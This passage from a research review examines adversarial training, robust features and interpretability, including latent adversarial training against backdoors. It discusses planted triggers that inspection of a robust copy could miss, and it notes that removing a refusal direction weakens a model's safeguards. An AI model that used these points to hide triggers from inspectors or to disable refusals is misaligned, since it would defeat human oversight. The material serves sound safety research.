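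Ladner and Althoff tried to fix this by training the SAE on perturbed activations, without changing GPT-2. Their best method cut the guaranteed upper limit on the SAE's error by about 90%, but even then only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive a perturbation. They think the problem is partly caused by GPT-2, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next token 21% of the time. It would be natural to repeat the test on the adversarially trained GPT-2, but nobody seems to have done so.

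### How large a circuit has to be

To compare the models' computations, Elimadi looked for circuits in each model by treating it as a graph with 156 nodes (144 attention heads and 12 other processing layers) and 32,491 edges.

1. Run each prompt and a corrupted copy in which the two names have swapped places.
2. Use gradients to estimate how much the answer would change if an edge carried its corrupted value instead of its clean one.
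3. Keep the $k$ edges with the largest estimated effects at their clean values, and give all the others their corrupted values.
4. Measure how much of the original behaviour remains.

With $Y$ for the difference between the two names' logits, the faithfulness of a circuit is

$$F(k)=\frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k)-Y(\text{corrupted})}{Y(\text{clean})-Y(\text{corrupted})} .$$

If the difference is 4 for the clean model and −4 for the corrupted one, a circuit that gives 3.2 has a faithfulness of 7.2/8, or 90%. Elimadi tested 16 circuit sizes from one edge to the full graph, each roughly double the last, and recorded the smallest size that reached each faithfulness level.

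| Faithfulness | Edges, standard | Edges, robust |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model needs a much smaller circuit than the standard model to explain nearly all of the behaviour, but not to explain it roughly. Elimadi regards anything below 85% faithfulness as too unfaithful to count as a circuit, but a person who could inspect only a few hundred edges would recover more of the standard model's behaviour than of the robust model's. The full curves also show that the gaps at 90% and 95% are smaller than the edge counts suggest.

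| Edges kept | Faithfulness, standard | Faithfulness, robust |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The standard model's curve is almost flat between 1,000 and 8,000 edges, so a difference of a few percentage points in faithfulness corresponds to a fourfold difference in circuit size. The robust model passes 95% faithfulness at 2,000 edges but drops to 92% at 4,000. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as it grew, the robust model would need 8,000 edges and the standard model 16,000, a twofold difference instead of an eightfold one. The robust model's advantage at 90% remains under this stricter rule.

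The result held for the other robust models. All four that passed the masking check reached 90% with 1,000 or 2,000 edges and 95% with 2,000. In a second pair, trained on different web text, the standard model needed 4,000 edges to reach 90% and 8,000 to reach 95%, while the robust model needed 1,000 and 2,000. However, Elimadi compared all four robust models with the same standard model and didn't measure how much the standard model's result varies between training runs. Elimadi also ran circuit recovery on only one set of 200 prompts.

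The circuit sizes are upper limits, because a better ranking of edges might find smaller circuits in both models and change the gap between them. With very few edges, faithfulness was close to −1, which means the circuit did much worse than the fully corrupted model. Elimadi suggests that the ranking includes edges that work against the correct answer, since it ignores the sign of their effect.

A second task gives weaker support. In the Greater-Than task, the model reads the year an event began and should predict a later year for its end. The score is the probability it gives to valid years minus the probability it gives to all others. The standard model scored 0.671 and the robust one 0.442, and scores fell further as the models became more robust. The robust model's circuit again needed fewer edges to reach 95% faithfulness (2,000, compared with 8,000), but it reproduces a weaker version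 of the behaviour.

The evidence on language-model circuits comes from a single-author preprint about one small model, with one task on which the standard and robust versions perform equally well. Even at its best, the robust model needs 1,000 edges to reach 90%, far more than a person can easily read as an explanation.

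## Using robust features to find spurious correlations

A classifier can score well by relying on a spurious feature, a cue that predicts the label in the data but isn't part of the thing labelled. For example, many photographs of cows show green pasture, and a network that relies on the pasture may fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Finding these cues by hand is slow, because someone has to guess each cue and then label the photographs that contain it. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups instead searched for cues using the units in the last hidden layer of a robust network. People can often recognize what these units respond to, so a unit can serve as a ready-made detector of grass, wires or dog collars. The groups usually used these detectors to inspect a different, standard network.

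### Features that predict errors

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) introduces Barlow, a method that examines one class at a time.

1. Run the class's images through a robust ResNet-50, trained with an L2 budget of 3, and record the 2,048 activations in its last hidden layer. These are the robust features.
2. Run the same images through the network under inspection and note which ones it gets wrong.
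3. Keep the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the network is wrong.
4. Fit a decision tree, at most three levels deep, that predicts the errors from these features. Each branch ends in a rule such as "feature 1456 is below 0.36".
5. Keep the rules that cover more than 20% of the errors and pick out images with an error rate more than 10 percentage points above the class average.
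6. Show a person what each feature in the rule responds to.

The last step uses three kinds of picture: the photographs that most activate the feature, heat maps of where the feature is active in each photograph, and feature attacks. A heat map can show that a feature responds to the ground and not to the sky or water. A feature attack is feature visualization that starts from a photograph and amplifies the feature. It takes 500 gradient steps of size 1, with an L2 limit too large to have any effect. In one case, the heat maps highlighted a monkey's body, tail or face in different photographs, which left it unclear what the feature responded to. The feature attack resolved this by adding limbs and tails.

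The class can be all images with a given true label, which reveals what the network misses, or all images the network gives that label, which reveals its false alarms. The table shows rules for a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet's training images. The last column follows from the share of errors each rule covers.

| Class | Rule | Error rate, whole class | Error rate under the rule | Error rate elsewhere |
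|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purse (true label) | Little sign of a buckle | 30.9% | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Monastery (true label) | Little greenery | 38.6% | 63.5% | 31.8% |
| Maillot, a swimsuit (true label) | Much water | 65.9% | 75.6% | 58.9% |
| Tiger cat (true label) | No close-up of the face | 49.7% | 87.5% | 36.9% |
| Baseball (true label) | Little visible stitching | 10.7% | 30.3% | 0.5% |
| Rhodesian ridgeback (predicted label) | No dog collar | 20.9% | 31.8% | 16.3% |

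These rules describe different kinds of problem. A monastery without greenery is still a monastery, so the greenery is spurious. A cat's face and a baseball's stitching are parts of the object. Singla and colleagues call such features overemphasized when a network fails without them. But a photograph that hides a cat's face is harder for any person or network to classify, so a higher error rate doesn't show that the network overemphasizes the face. The analysis finds correlations with failure, and the researchers leave it to people to judge what kind of problem each one is.

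### Tests with workers and engineers

Singla and colleagues showed 1,200 sets of pictures to 312 online workers, usually five workers per set. For more than 800 of the features, the average ratings for ease of understanding and confidence were both above 3 on a five-point scale. Workers chose the heat map as the most useful view in 43% of answers, the feature attack in 18% and both together in 32%.

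Workers sometimes disagreed about what a feature showed even when they rated it as easy to describe. Their descriptions of one such feature, from the scuba diver class, included "tube or human", "glowing faces" and "monkey-like". The study did not compare these features with a standard network's, so it can't show how much adversarial training helped.

Fourteen machine learning practitioners at Microsoft then used Barlow for an hour each. All of them could describe the features for at least one of the two classes they examined, and ten could do so for both, although the first class came from a set chosen to be easy. One noticed that a feature used for seat belts seemed to detect hair. Most proposed collecting more varied training data. The study didn't test whether these proposals would have fixed anything, or whether the practitioners would have found the same problems by browsing misclassified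 photographs. The network they inspected was robust, so the study provides little evidence about using robust features to debug a standard one.

### Separating the object from its surroundings

Barlow analyzes a network's errors, so it finds nothing if every photograph of a class contains the same spurious cue and the network can rely on that cue to be right every time. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) therefore selects features by their contribution to the class score. It multiplies each feature's average activation, over the images that the robust ResNet-50 assigns to the class, by the feature's weight for that class, and selects the five features with the largest products.

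They did this for five features in each of 232 ImageNet classes, or 1,160 features in all. The classes included those on which several networks were most and least accurate. Five workers looked at the same three kinds of picture as in Barlow and said whether each feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. A feature counted as core if most workers chose the main object, and as spurious if most chose one of the other two answers. There were 1,000 core features and 160 spurious ones, and the spurious ones were spread over 93 classes. All five features were spurious for space bar, miniskirt and seat belt.

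Workers labeled each feature from five photographs, and Singla and Feizi extended the label to the 65 photographs of the class that activate the feature most. To check this step, they asked other workers to compare the top five of those photographs with the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers said the heat maps marked the same thing in both groups. The resulting dataset has 52,521 images, with heat maps that mark core and spurious regions.

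The heat maps make it possible to test any ImageNet classifier. With $m$ for the heat map, scaled from 0 to 1, and $z$ for Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, the test image is

$$x+\sigma\,(z\odot m),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel, so the noise is strongest where the feature is most active. A classifier that relies on the object should lose accuracy when the noise covers core regions and keep it when the noise covers spurious ones. Singla and Feizi preferred noise to blacking out the region, because blacked-out images are unlike anything in the training data.

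A standard ResNet-50 had 95.4% accuracy on drakes. Adding noise at σ = 0.25 to any spurious region, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 points, while adding it to any core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region did. Across four standard networks, the average drop was about the same for both kinds of region.

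That last result is the weakest, because noise can disturb a network even in parts of an image that contain no evidence. Chen and colleagues found that adding noise to whole photographs made a standard ResNet-50 misclassify more than half of those it had classified correctly. Similar drops from noise in core and spurious regions might therefore reflect a general sensitivity to noise. Adding the same noise to a random region would provide a useful baseline. The comparison within a class is more convincing. Water usually fills more of a photograph than a duck's head does, but the trends were similar when the researchers made the total noise about equal.

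### Cues that are enough by themselves

A network relies on a cue if it loses accuracy when the cue is removed. It relies on the cue more strongly if it predicts the class from the cue alone. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) calls such a cue a harmful spurious feature. Its main example is a bird feeder, which several networks label "hummingbird" even when the image contains no hummingbird.

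They look for combinations of units instead of single units. For class $k$, they multiply each activation in the last hidden layer by its weight for the class, giving a list $\psi_k(x)$ whose entries add up to the class's logit, apart from a constant. Principal component analysis then finds the perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ along which this list varies most across the class's training images. Component $l$ contributes

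$$\alpha_l(x)=s_l\;v_l^{\top}\big(\psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k\big)$$

to the logit, where $\bar\psi_k$ is the average list and $s_l$ is the sum of the entries of $v_l$.

For example, suppose a class's logit is the sum of contributions from two units. The units contribute 3 and 1 in photographs with a feeder, and 1 and 2 in photographs without one. Half the photographs have a feeder, so the average logit is 3.5. These contributions vary along only one direction, and the component for that direction adds 0.5 to the average when there is a feeder and subtracts 0.5 when there isn't. A feeder raises the first unit's contribution by 2 and lowers the second's by 1, and the component combines these changes into a net increase of 1 in the logit.

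The features came from a ResNet-50 trained to be robust under several norms. For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues synthesized an image for each of the 128 components with the most variation, starting from grey and allowing an L2 change of 30. They kept the ten images to which the network gave the highest probability of the class. A component counted as spurious if three things held:

- the synthesized image mainly showed something other than the class
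- so did the five training photographs with the highest values of $\alpha_l$
- the heat maps lay mostly off the object

One researcher labelled all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours, and a second checked the features marked as spurious. They agreed on 322 of these features, in 233 classes.

A version of the Salient ImageNet search that covered every class used looser criteria and found more spurious features, 630 in 357 classes. But it found none in 46 of 100 classes where Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed a harmful cue with photographs. One reason is that the five most important units for a class often respond to the same photographs. For "badger", three of the five had the same top five images. Principal components are perpendicular, so they tend to pick out different groups of photographs.

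To confirm the cues, Neuhaus and colleagues searched the nine million photographs in OpenImages for ones that showed a cue without its object. The robust network and three standard ones all labelled some photographs of graffiti "freight car" and some photographs of plants "koala". The photographs were unaltered, so the result doesn't depend on noise or on cutting anything out.

From such photographs they built Spurious ImageNet, with 75 images for each of 100 cues. To score a network on a class, they compare random test photographs of the class with random photographs of the cue. The score is the probability that the network rates the photograph of the class as more likely to show the class, and the network's overall score is the average over the 100 classes. A perfect score is 1, and a network that can't tell the two apart scores 0.5. A network can score high on a class and still often mistake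 the cue for it. One large network scored 0.93 for "quill" but labelled more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting as quills.

### Subtracting the cue

The same decomposition suggests a repair, which Neuhaus and colleagues call SpuFix. It removes the positive contributions of a class's spurious components, $\mathcal S_k$, from the logit:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x)=f_k(x)-\sum_{l\in\mathcal S_k}\max\{\alpha_l(x),0\}$$

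In the two-unit example, a feeder no longer adds 0.5 to the logit, although its absence still subtracts 0.5. The method needs no retraining or new labels.

To repair a different network, SpuFix finds the direction in that network's last hidden layer that varies most closely with $\alpha_l$ over the class's training images, then removes the positive part along that direction.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Spurious ImageNet score | Score after SpuFix |
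|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50, source of the components | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| Another robust ResNet-50, trained with L2 attacks | 57.9% | 0.651 | 0.764 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 0.851 | 0.860 |
| Standard ResNet-101 | 82.8% | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| Standard vision transformer, ViT-B | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ViT-B, first trained on the larger ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |

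SpuFix lowered the first network's accuracy by 0.6 points and barely changed the standard networks' accuracy. Some of the lost accuracy had come from relying on spurious correlations. For example, many test photographs labelled "puck" show ice hockey players and no visible puck, so a network can classify them correctly only by using the players.

Neuhaus and colleagues used the components to help choose the test photographs as well as to define the repair, which could exaggerate the repair's benefit. They therefore collected 30 photographs of feeders, flags and canal-side buildings without using any network. The robust network gave 21 of these photographs the label associated with the cue before the repair, and 7 after it.

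### Fewer features to check

A ResNet-50 combines all 2,048 features for every class, so a person who checks five or ten of them might miss most of what determines a decision. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the hidden layers fixed and retrained the final layer to use few features. They added a penalty on its weights β, known as the elastic net:

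$$\lambda\Big[\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\|\beta\|_2^2+\alpha\|\beta\|_1\Big]$$

The L1 part of the penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, much as training against L-infinity attacks does to the pixel weights of a linear classifier. Accuracy was then measured with all the features and with only the ten that had the largest weights for each class.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Ordinary final layer, all / top ten | Sparse final layer, all / top ten |
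|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.0% / 58.5% | 72.2% / 69.8% |
| Robust | 61.2% / 29.0% | 60.0% / 45.8% |

With the sparse layer, ten features per class preserve 97% of the standard network's accuracy but only 76% of the robust network's. A short list of features explains less of the robust network's decisions, which is consistent with the network dissection results, where robust networks had fewer object detectors. On a set of ten kinds of place, however, the top ten features were nearly enough for both networks. The figures also suggest that using five features per class, as in Salient ImageNet, leaves out much of what the robust network uses, although Singla and Feizi ranked features by their average contribution and not by weight alone.

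Wong and colleagues tested whether people could use the shorter lists of features. Workers saw synthesized images of five features that a robust ResNet-50 used for an unnamed class, along with each feature's weight. They predicted which of three photographs the network would rate as most likely to belong to that class. They were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the ordinary one, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Both conditions used the same robust hidden layers, so the gain comes from sparsity.

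To find spurious cues, they examined a standard ResNet-50 directly. Workers saw photographs from two classes that strongly activated a shared feature, described any common pattern, and said whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. Workers could identify the pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer. The researchers then added some of the cues to photographs. Adding a chain-link fence changed the network's prediction to "ballplayer", and adding water changed it to "snorkel". Singla and Feizi overlook this experiment when they write that the approach can't analyse the failures of standard networks. They object more convincingly that the workers saw no heat maps and that photographs from two classes can have several things in common.

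### Inspecting one network through another

The features a robust network supplies may not be ones that the inspected network computes. Singla and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest treating them as attributes of the data. If a standard network misclassifies images of monasteries more often when they lack greenery, that is a fact about the standard network, regardless of which network detected the greenery.

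Robust features can't reveal a spurious cue that the robust network has learned to ignore. Suppose every photograph of one class came from a camera that leaves a faint pixel pattern, changing no value by more than 1/255. A standard network could learn to recognize the class by this pattern. Adversarial training would remove any dependence on it, since an attacker could erase the pattern or add it to other photographs while staying well within the usual limits on perturbation size. None of the robust features would then respond to the pattern, so a person looking through them would have no reason to suspect it.

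There is some evidence that robust features describe standard networks less completely than robust ones. With one-level decision trees, Barlow found a rule that met its thresholds in 97.7% of classes for a robust ResNet-50's misses and 59.6% for a standard one's. For false alarms, the figures were 78.7% and 21.1%. With three-level trees, the difference disappeared for misses (89.9% and 90.0%) but remained for false alarms (80.4% and 64.9%). Robust networks make more errors, which could affect these counts, but Singla and colleagues report that their trees also separated errors better for the robust network among classes with similar error rates.

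The SpuFix results also suggest that robust networks resemble each other more than they resemble standard ones. The components came from one robust network, where the repair closed 36% of the gap between the network's score and a perfect 1. It closed 32% of the gap for the second robust network, which was trained differently, but only 6% for the standard ResNet-50 and 19% for the standard ResNet-101. The repair may also miss a cue that is present in a standard network because a single matching direction locates it poorly.

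All of these groups except Wong and colleagues had to show that a cue found in a robust network also matters to a standard one. Barlow's check is correlational, since it uses the standard network's own errors. Salient ImageNet goes further by changing the image and recording how four standard networks respond. Neuhaus and colleagues have the most direct check, because standard networks gave the wrong label to real photographs that contained only the cue. Their results don't give a rate of transfer, though, because they kept only photographs on which the networks agreed. For Spurious ImageNet, at least two of the four networks had to predict the class.

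These checks can remove false leads, but each one starts with a cue already found through the robust network, so they can't find any others. Working directly on the standard network avoids this problem in principle, but workers looking at photographs still wouldn't notice a faint pixel pattern.

### Adversarial training can add spurious cues

The robust network may also rely on cues that the standard network hardly uses. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) argues from theory and experiments that adversarial training with the L1 or L2 norm makes networks rely more on spurious features. With the L-infinity norm, it finds this effect only when the spurious features are larger in scale than the core ones.

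A small example shows how the norm can matter. Suppose a core feature is +1 or −1 and always equals the label, and a spurious feature of the same size equals it 90% of the time. An L2 attacker with a budget of 1.2 can reverse the core feature, so a classifier that uses it alone is always wrong under attack. A classifier that adds the two features has a margin of 2 when both are correct, and the attack can lower that by only 1.2 × √2, or about 1.7, so this classifier is right under attack 90% of the time. Training against this attacker rewards using the spurious feature, even though the core feature is perfect on unmodified data.

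An L-infinity attacker can move both features by the full budget, so adding them gives no protection. With a budget of 0.8, the core feature survives on its own, and with 1.2, neither survives. But if the spurious feature were +3 or −3, it would survive the larger attack and again give 90%.

The example also illustrates their finding that spurious correlations can improve robustness to attacks as long as they hold in the test data. Without the spurious feature, accuracy under the L2 attack would fall from 90% to zero. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that earlier accounts, which traced adversarial vulnerability to spurious correlations, are incomplete. But when the correlation changes, for instance when a network trained on cows in pastures is tested on cows on beaches, adversarial training can make the network less reliable on unattacked photographs.

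The robust networks in Barlow and Salient ImageNet both had L2 adversarial training, the kind that should add spurious cues, so some of the cues they reveal may matter mainly to the robust network. The scores on Spurious ImageNet are consistent with this, since the two robust networks scored 0.630 and 0.651 and the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.851. They don't prove it, because the test photographs were selected using a robust network's components and more accurate networks tended to score higher. Running standard networks on a larger set of photographs collected without using any network, like the 30 that Neuhaus and colleagues collected, would allow a fairer comparison.

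## Adversarial training as a way to make models easier to inspect

Some AI safety researchers propose adversarially training the models they worry about so that people can inspect those models directly, rather than only using robust networks to study other classifiers.

In their survey, Räuker and colleagues divide interpretability methods into post hoc ones, applied to a finished model, and intrinsic ones, which change the training to make the model easier to study. They list adversarial training as intrinsic, citing the feature visualizations that Engstrom and colleagues got from robust networks. Stephen Casper, a co-author of the survey, argued for intrinsic methods in his 2023 blog series, the *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. He points out that intrinsic and post hoc methods almost never conflict, so researchers could train a network to be easy to inspect and still use every existing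 tool on it. He wants them to combine adversarial training with other intrinsic methods, such as building networks from separate modules or making neurons compete to be active. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan the same year, he complained that benchmarks push developers towards better task performance, with no comparable pressure towards interpretability.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness*, Bereska (2024) proposed a research plan that includes training methods meant to make models both more robust and easier to interpret. One planned experiment is to train standard and robust models on the same tasks, extract their circuits and compare them, much as Elimadi later did with GPT-2.

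The pictures made by Engstrom and colleagues are the best-known evidence for the idea, but the team did not use them to find or fix a fault in a network. Their work does not show whether clearer pictures help with the tasks safety researchers have in mind.

### A different aim from removing bad behaviour

Safety researchers also use adversarial training to stop models from misbehaving. Latent adversarial training, a variant developed for this purpose, perturbs the activations in a hidden layer instead of the input. If $h_\theta$ computes the activations up to that layer and $g_\theta$ computes the rest, training solves

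$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The attack can put a model into internal states that testers don't know how to produce with any input. *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing* (Casper, 2024) compares this to designing a building to withstand five times its maximum load. The paper reports that the method made language models harder to trick into harmful answers, and that it was fairly successful at removing backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) without knowledge of the trigger.

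Adversarial training for inspection has to make a model's internal workings easier to see, whether or not it changes the model's behaviour. If the aim is instead to change behaviour, people can judge the training by behaviour alone. The two aims can conflict, because if training removes most of a backdoor, what remains may be harder to find than the original.

Still, latent adversarial training might serve both aims. In his 2023 posts, Casper expected it to have most or all of the benefits of ordinary adversarial training.

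### Predictive features that look like noise

The case for training models to be inspected depends on four claims:

- Standard models rely partly on features that predict the right answer but that people can't recognize.
- Adversarial training removes these features.
- People can understand the features that remain.
- Understanding them helps people find dangerous behaviour.

The best evidence for unrecognizable features comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so under attack:

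$$\mathbb E\big[y f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\,y f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0 .$$

In Tsipras's problem with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, the scaled average of the weak features has a usefulness of 0.89. An attack that moves every feature by 0.04 lowers this to −0.89. The same attack lowers the strong feature's usefulness only from 0.90 to 0.86.

To show that real photographs contain useful features that aren't robust, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They made small adversarial changes to each photograph until a standard network assigned it a chosen wrong label, then gave it that label. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be labelled as a cat. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

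| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked towards a class fixed by the true one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new network must have learned the classes from the perturbations, since the visible content of the images doesn't match their labels.

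One doubt is that the attacks might add faint traces of recognizable features, such as a little blue sky for "airplane". Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that robust features could explain at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy when the target classes were random. The last row of the table is harder to explain this way. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns from visible content will call dogs cats and get ordinary photographs wrong. The perturbations must therefore contain enough information to outweigh the visible content.

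### Adversarial examples that are only bugs

Nakkiran (2019) replied in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 while requiring ten other networks of the same kind to keep giving the correct label. This stops the attack from using features the networks share. He then repeated the relabelling experiment, shifting each class to the next one.

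| Attack | Also fools a newly trained network | Test accuracy after training on the relabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| PGD, L2 | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 1.7% | 2.8% |

Each attack fooled the network it was designed against at least 98% of the time. But a new network trained on Nakkiran's perturbed images learned nothing about the true classes from the perturbations, so it learned to associate the visible content with the wrong label.

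He also trained a vulnerable model on data that contain no brittle features. Each image is all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand L-infinity attacks of 0.9 on this data. A ResNet-18 trained until it had memorized the wrong labels was fooled by attacks of 0.01, but it was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data.

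Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that useful features cause some adversarial vulnerability, not that they account for all adversarial examples. The weaker claim is enough for the inspection argument, and ordinary PGD seems to exploit mostly useful features. The distinction affects how much useful information a model loses in becoming robust, because removing a predictive feature discards such information and removing a bug does not. Overlapping features, the cause Gorton and Lewis propose, may instead explain some of the attacks.

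People can make some sense of these features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images. When given a choice of labels, they scored well above chance on most of the images.

Filan raised a deeper objection in his interview with Casper. A feature that looks like noise might make sense once someone finds the right explanation, just as a pattern in mathematics can look random until someone finds a proof that makes sense of it. Casper agreed that this was possible, but thought it would require describing features in different basic terms and a lot of automation. If such explanations exist, researchers could eventually explain standard models without retraining them. The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues rule out only the easier approach of looking at a feature and putting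 it into words.

### What adversarial training takes out

Ilyas and colleagues also tested which features a robust network keeps. They made new training images by representation inversion. For each training photograph, they started from an unrelated photograph and adjusted it to match the training photograph's activations in the robust network's last hidden layer. A new network trained on these images, without adversarial training, had good accuracy on the original test photographs, both clean and attacked. Images made with a standard network also gave good clean accuracy, but almost no robustness. The robust network's last layer had evidently dropped much of what makes standard classifiers easy to attack.

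Their theory suggests that these features fade gradually. Suppose two classes follow normal distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the data vary in each direction. The gradient of the standard classifier is $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. For small L2 budgets, a close approximation to adversarial training replaces $\Sigma$ with

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

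where $I$ is the identity matrix and λ shrinks as the budget grows.

For example, let the class means be ±1 in a direction with variance 1, and ±0.1 in a second direction with variance 0.01. The standard classifier gives these directions weights of 1 and 10, so its gradient points almost entirely along the second, which an attacker can easily reverse. With λ = 10, the weights become about 0.84 and 0.73. The second direction loses most of its influence, but someone inspecting the classifier would still have to account for it.

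Adversarial training also removes a model's reliance only on features that an attacker can change within the chosen perturbation budget. It can even increase reliance on spurious cues, as Moayeri and colleagues found for L2 training.

The claim that people can understand what remains has weaker support. Ilyas and colleagues argue that explanations can't be both faithful and meaningful to people while a model relies on non-robust features. By their argument, robustness is necessary for such explanations but doesn't guarantee them. They conclude that training must explicitly include human assumptions to produce models that are both robust and interpretable. The earlier results also suggest that robustness alone isn't enough. People understood synthesized images better when they came from a robust network, but the network had no clear advantage with photographs, and the robust GPT-2 still needed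 a large circuit for one simple task.

### The price in capability and computation

If people can't interpret some predictive features, a model that doesn't use them will probably do worse at its task. Robust image classifiers lose accuracy, and the robust GPT-2 kept one skill but lost part of another, which is consistent with this. Räuker and colleagues warn that developers may not adopt safer, more interpretable methods if those methods make their models less competitive.

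In the interview with Filan, Casper accepted that intrinsic methods usually lower performance. He thinks researchers should look for a good compromise and compare methods by how much interpretability each adds relative to the performance it loses. Some losses may also be avoidable. Ilyas and colleagues describe a problem in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but standard training produces a fragile one. Nobody knows how often real tasks are like this, so researchers still need to find out how much of the loss is avoidable.

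The extra computation looks like the smaller obstacle. Elimadi made an already trained GPT-2 robust in 1,908 further training steps, each with its own attack. Casper reports that a targeted form of latent adversarial training beat an earlier defence, R2D2, with 35 to 750 times less computation, depending on the counting method. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces computation by focusing on the components most relevant to the unwanted behaviour.

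These savings come from work on preventing harmful outputs, and they may not carry over to inspection. Concentrating on known components requires locating them first, and it may do little for the parts of the model where an unknown problem could be.

### Dangerous concepts and small perturbations

Adversarial training on images concerns changes that people barely notice, but a dangerous behaviour may depend on something plainly visible. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to label photographs containing a fork as "cicada". They also planted behaviours triggered by a 64-by-64-pixel sticker. If such a sticker typically changes each colour value by 0.3, the total change has an L2 length of about 33, eleven times the usual training budget of 3. Robustness within that budget doesn't stop a network from learning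 the sticker, and there is no obvious reason it would make the sticker easier to find.

The best reply is latent adversarial training, which applies the perturbations where a model represents more abstract concepts. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) measured its effect on how a language model represents the decision to refuse a request. The study compared three versions of Llama 2 7B, a chat model from Meta: the original, one trained further against perturbed word embeddings, and one trained further against perturbed activations in the fourth layer.

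Researchers paired 100 harmful instructions with 100 harmless ones and computed the difference in activations for each pair. They then used singular value decomposition to find the perpendicular directions that account for most of these differences.

| Version | First direction | Second direction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 54.2% |
| Embedding-space training | 43.8% | 4.8% | 48.6% |
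| Latent training | 54% | 20% | 74% |

After latent training, two directions captured about three quarters of the variation, so a short description covers more of it. Embedding-space training made the differences slightly more spread out. In Elimadi's GPT-2, by contrast, similar training gave simpler activations, but the models and measures differ too much for a direct comparison.

The result is modest evidence that latent training can reorganize a safety-relevant concept, but it doesn't show that people understand the model better. The harmful and harmless instructions came from different datasets, so the directions may partly reflect topic or style, and Abbas and colleagues say they are unsure what the directions mean. Most of the gain came from the second direction, which makes refusal less like a single switch. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that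 separates recognizing harm from carrying out the refusal, but Abbas and colleagues did not test whether their two directions match that division.

Removing the main refusal direction from a model's activations weakened its refusals, and the version with latent training resisted this least when the direction came from its own activations. A compact representation that helps an inspector can also help anyone with access to the model's internals disable a safeguard.

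### Inspecting a robust copy

A developer who doesn't want to lose performance might deploy the standard model and inspect a robust copy. But the copy may lack the feature that causes trouble in the deployed model. The developer could then miss a planted trigger too faint for people to see, like the camera pattern in the discussion of spurious cues.

Deploying the robust model avoids this problem but brings back the loss of capability. Otherwise, inspectors can use the copy to identify possible faults and test each one on the deployed model, as Neuhaus and colleagues did with spurious cues. This works only for faults that both models share. Training the copy to reproduce the deployed model's internal representations, as Croce and colleagues did with CLIP, could lead the two models to share more faults. It would not help with a faint trigger, because the copy learns to treat an image with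 the trigger like one without it.

### Clear pictures that people misread

Better pictures may also make inspectors too confident. In Bhusal's study, students trusted robust networks more because of their clearer maps, although those networks were less accurate. Bereska lists such illusions, and the false sense of security they could create, among the risks of the research plan.

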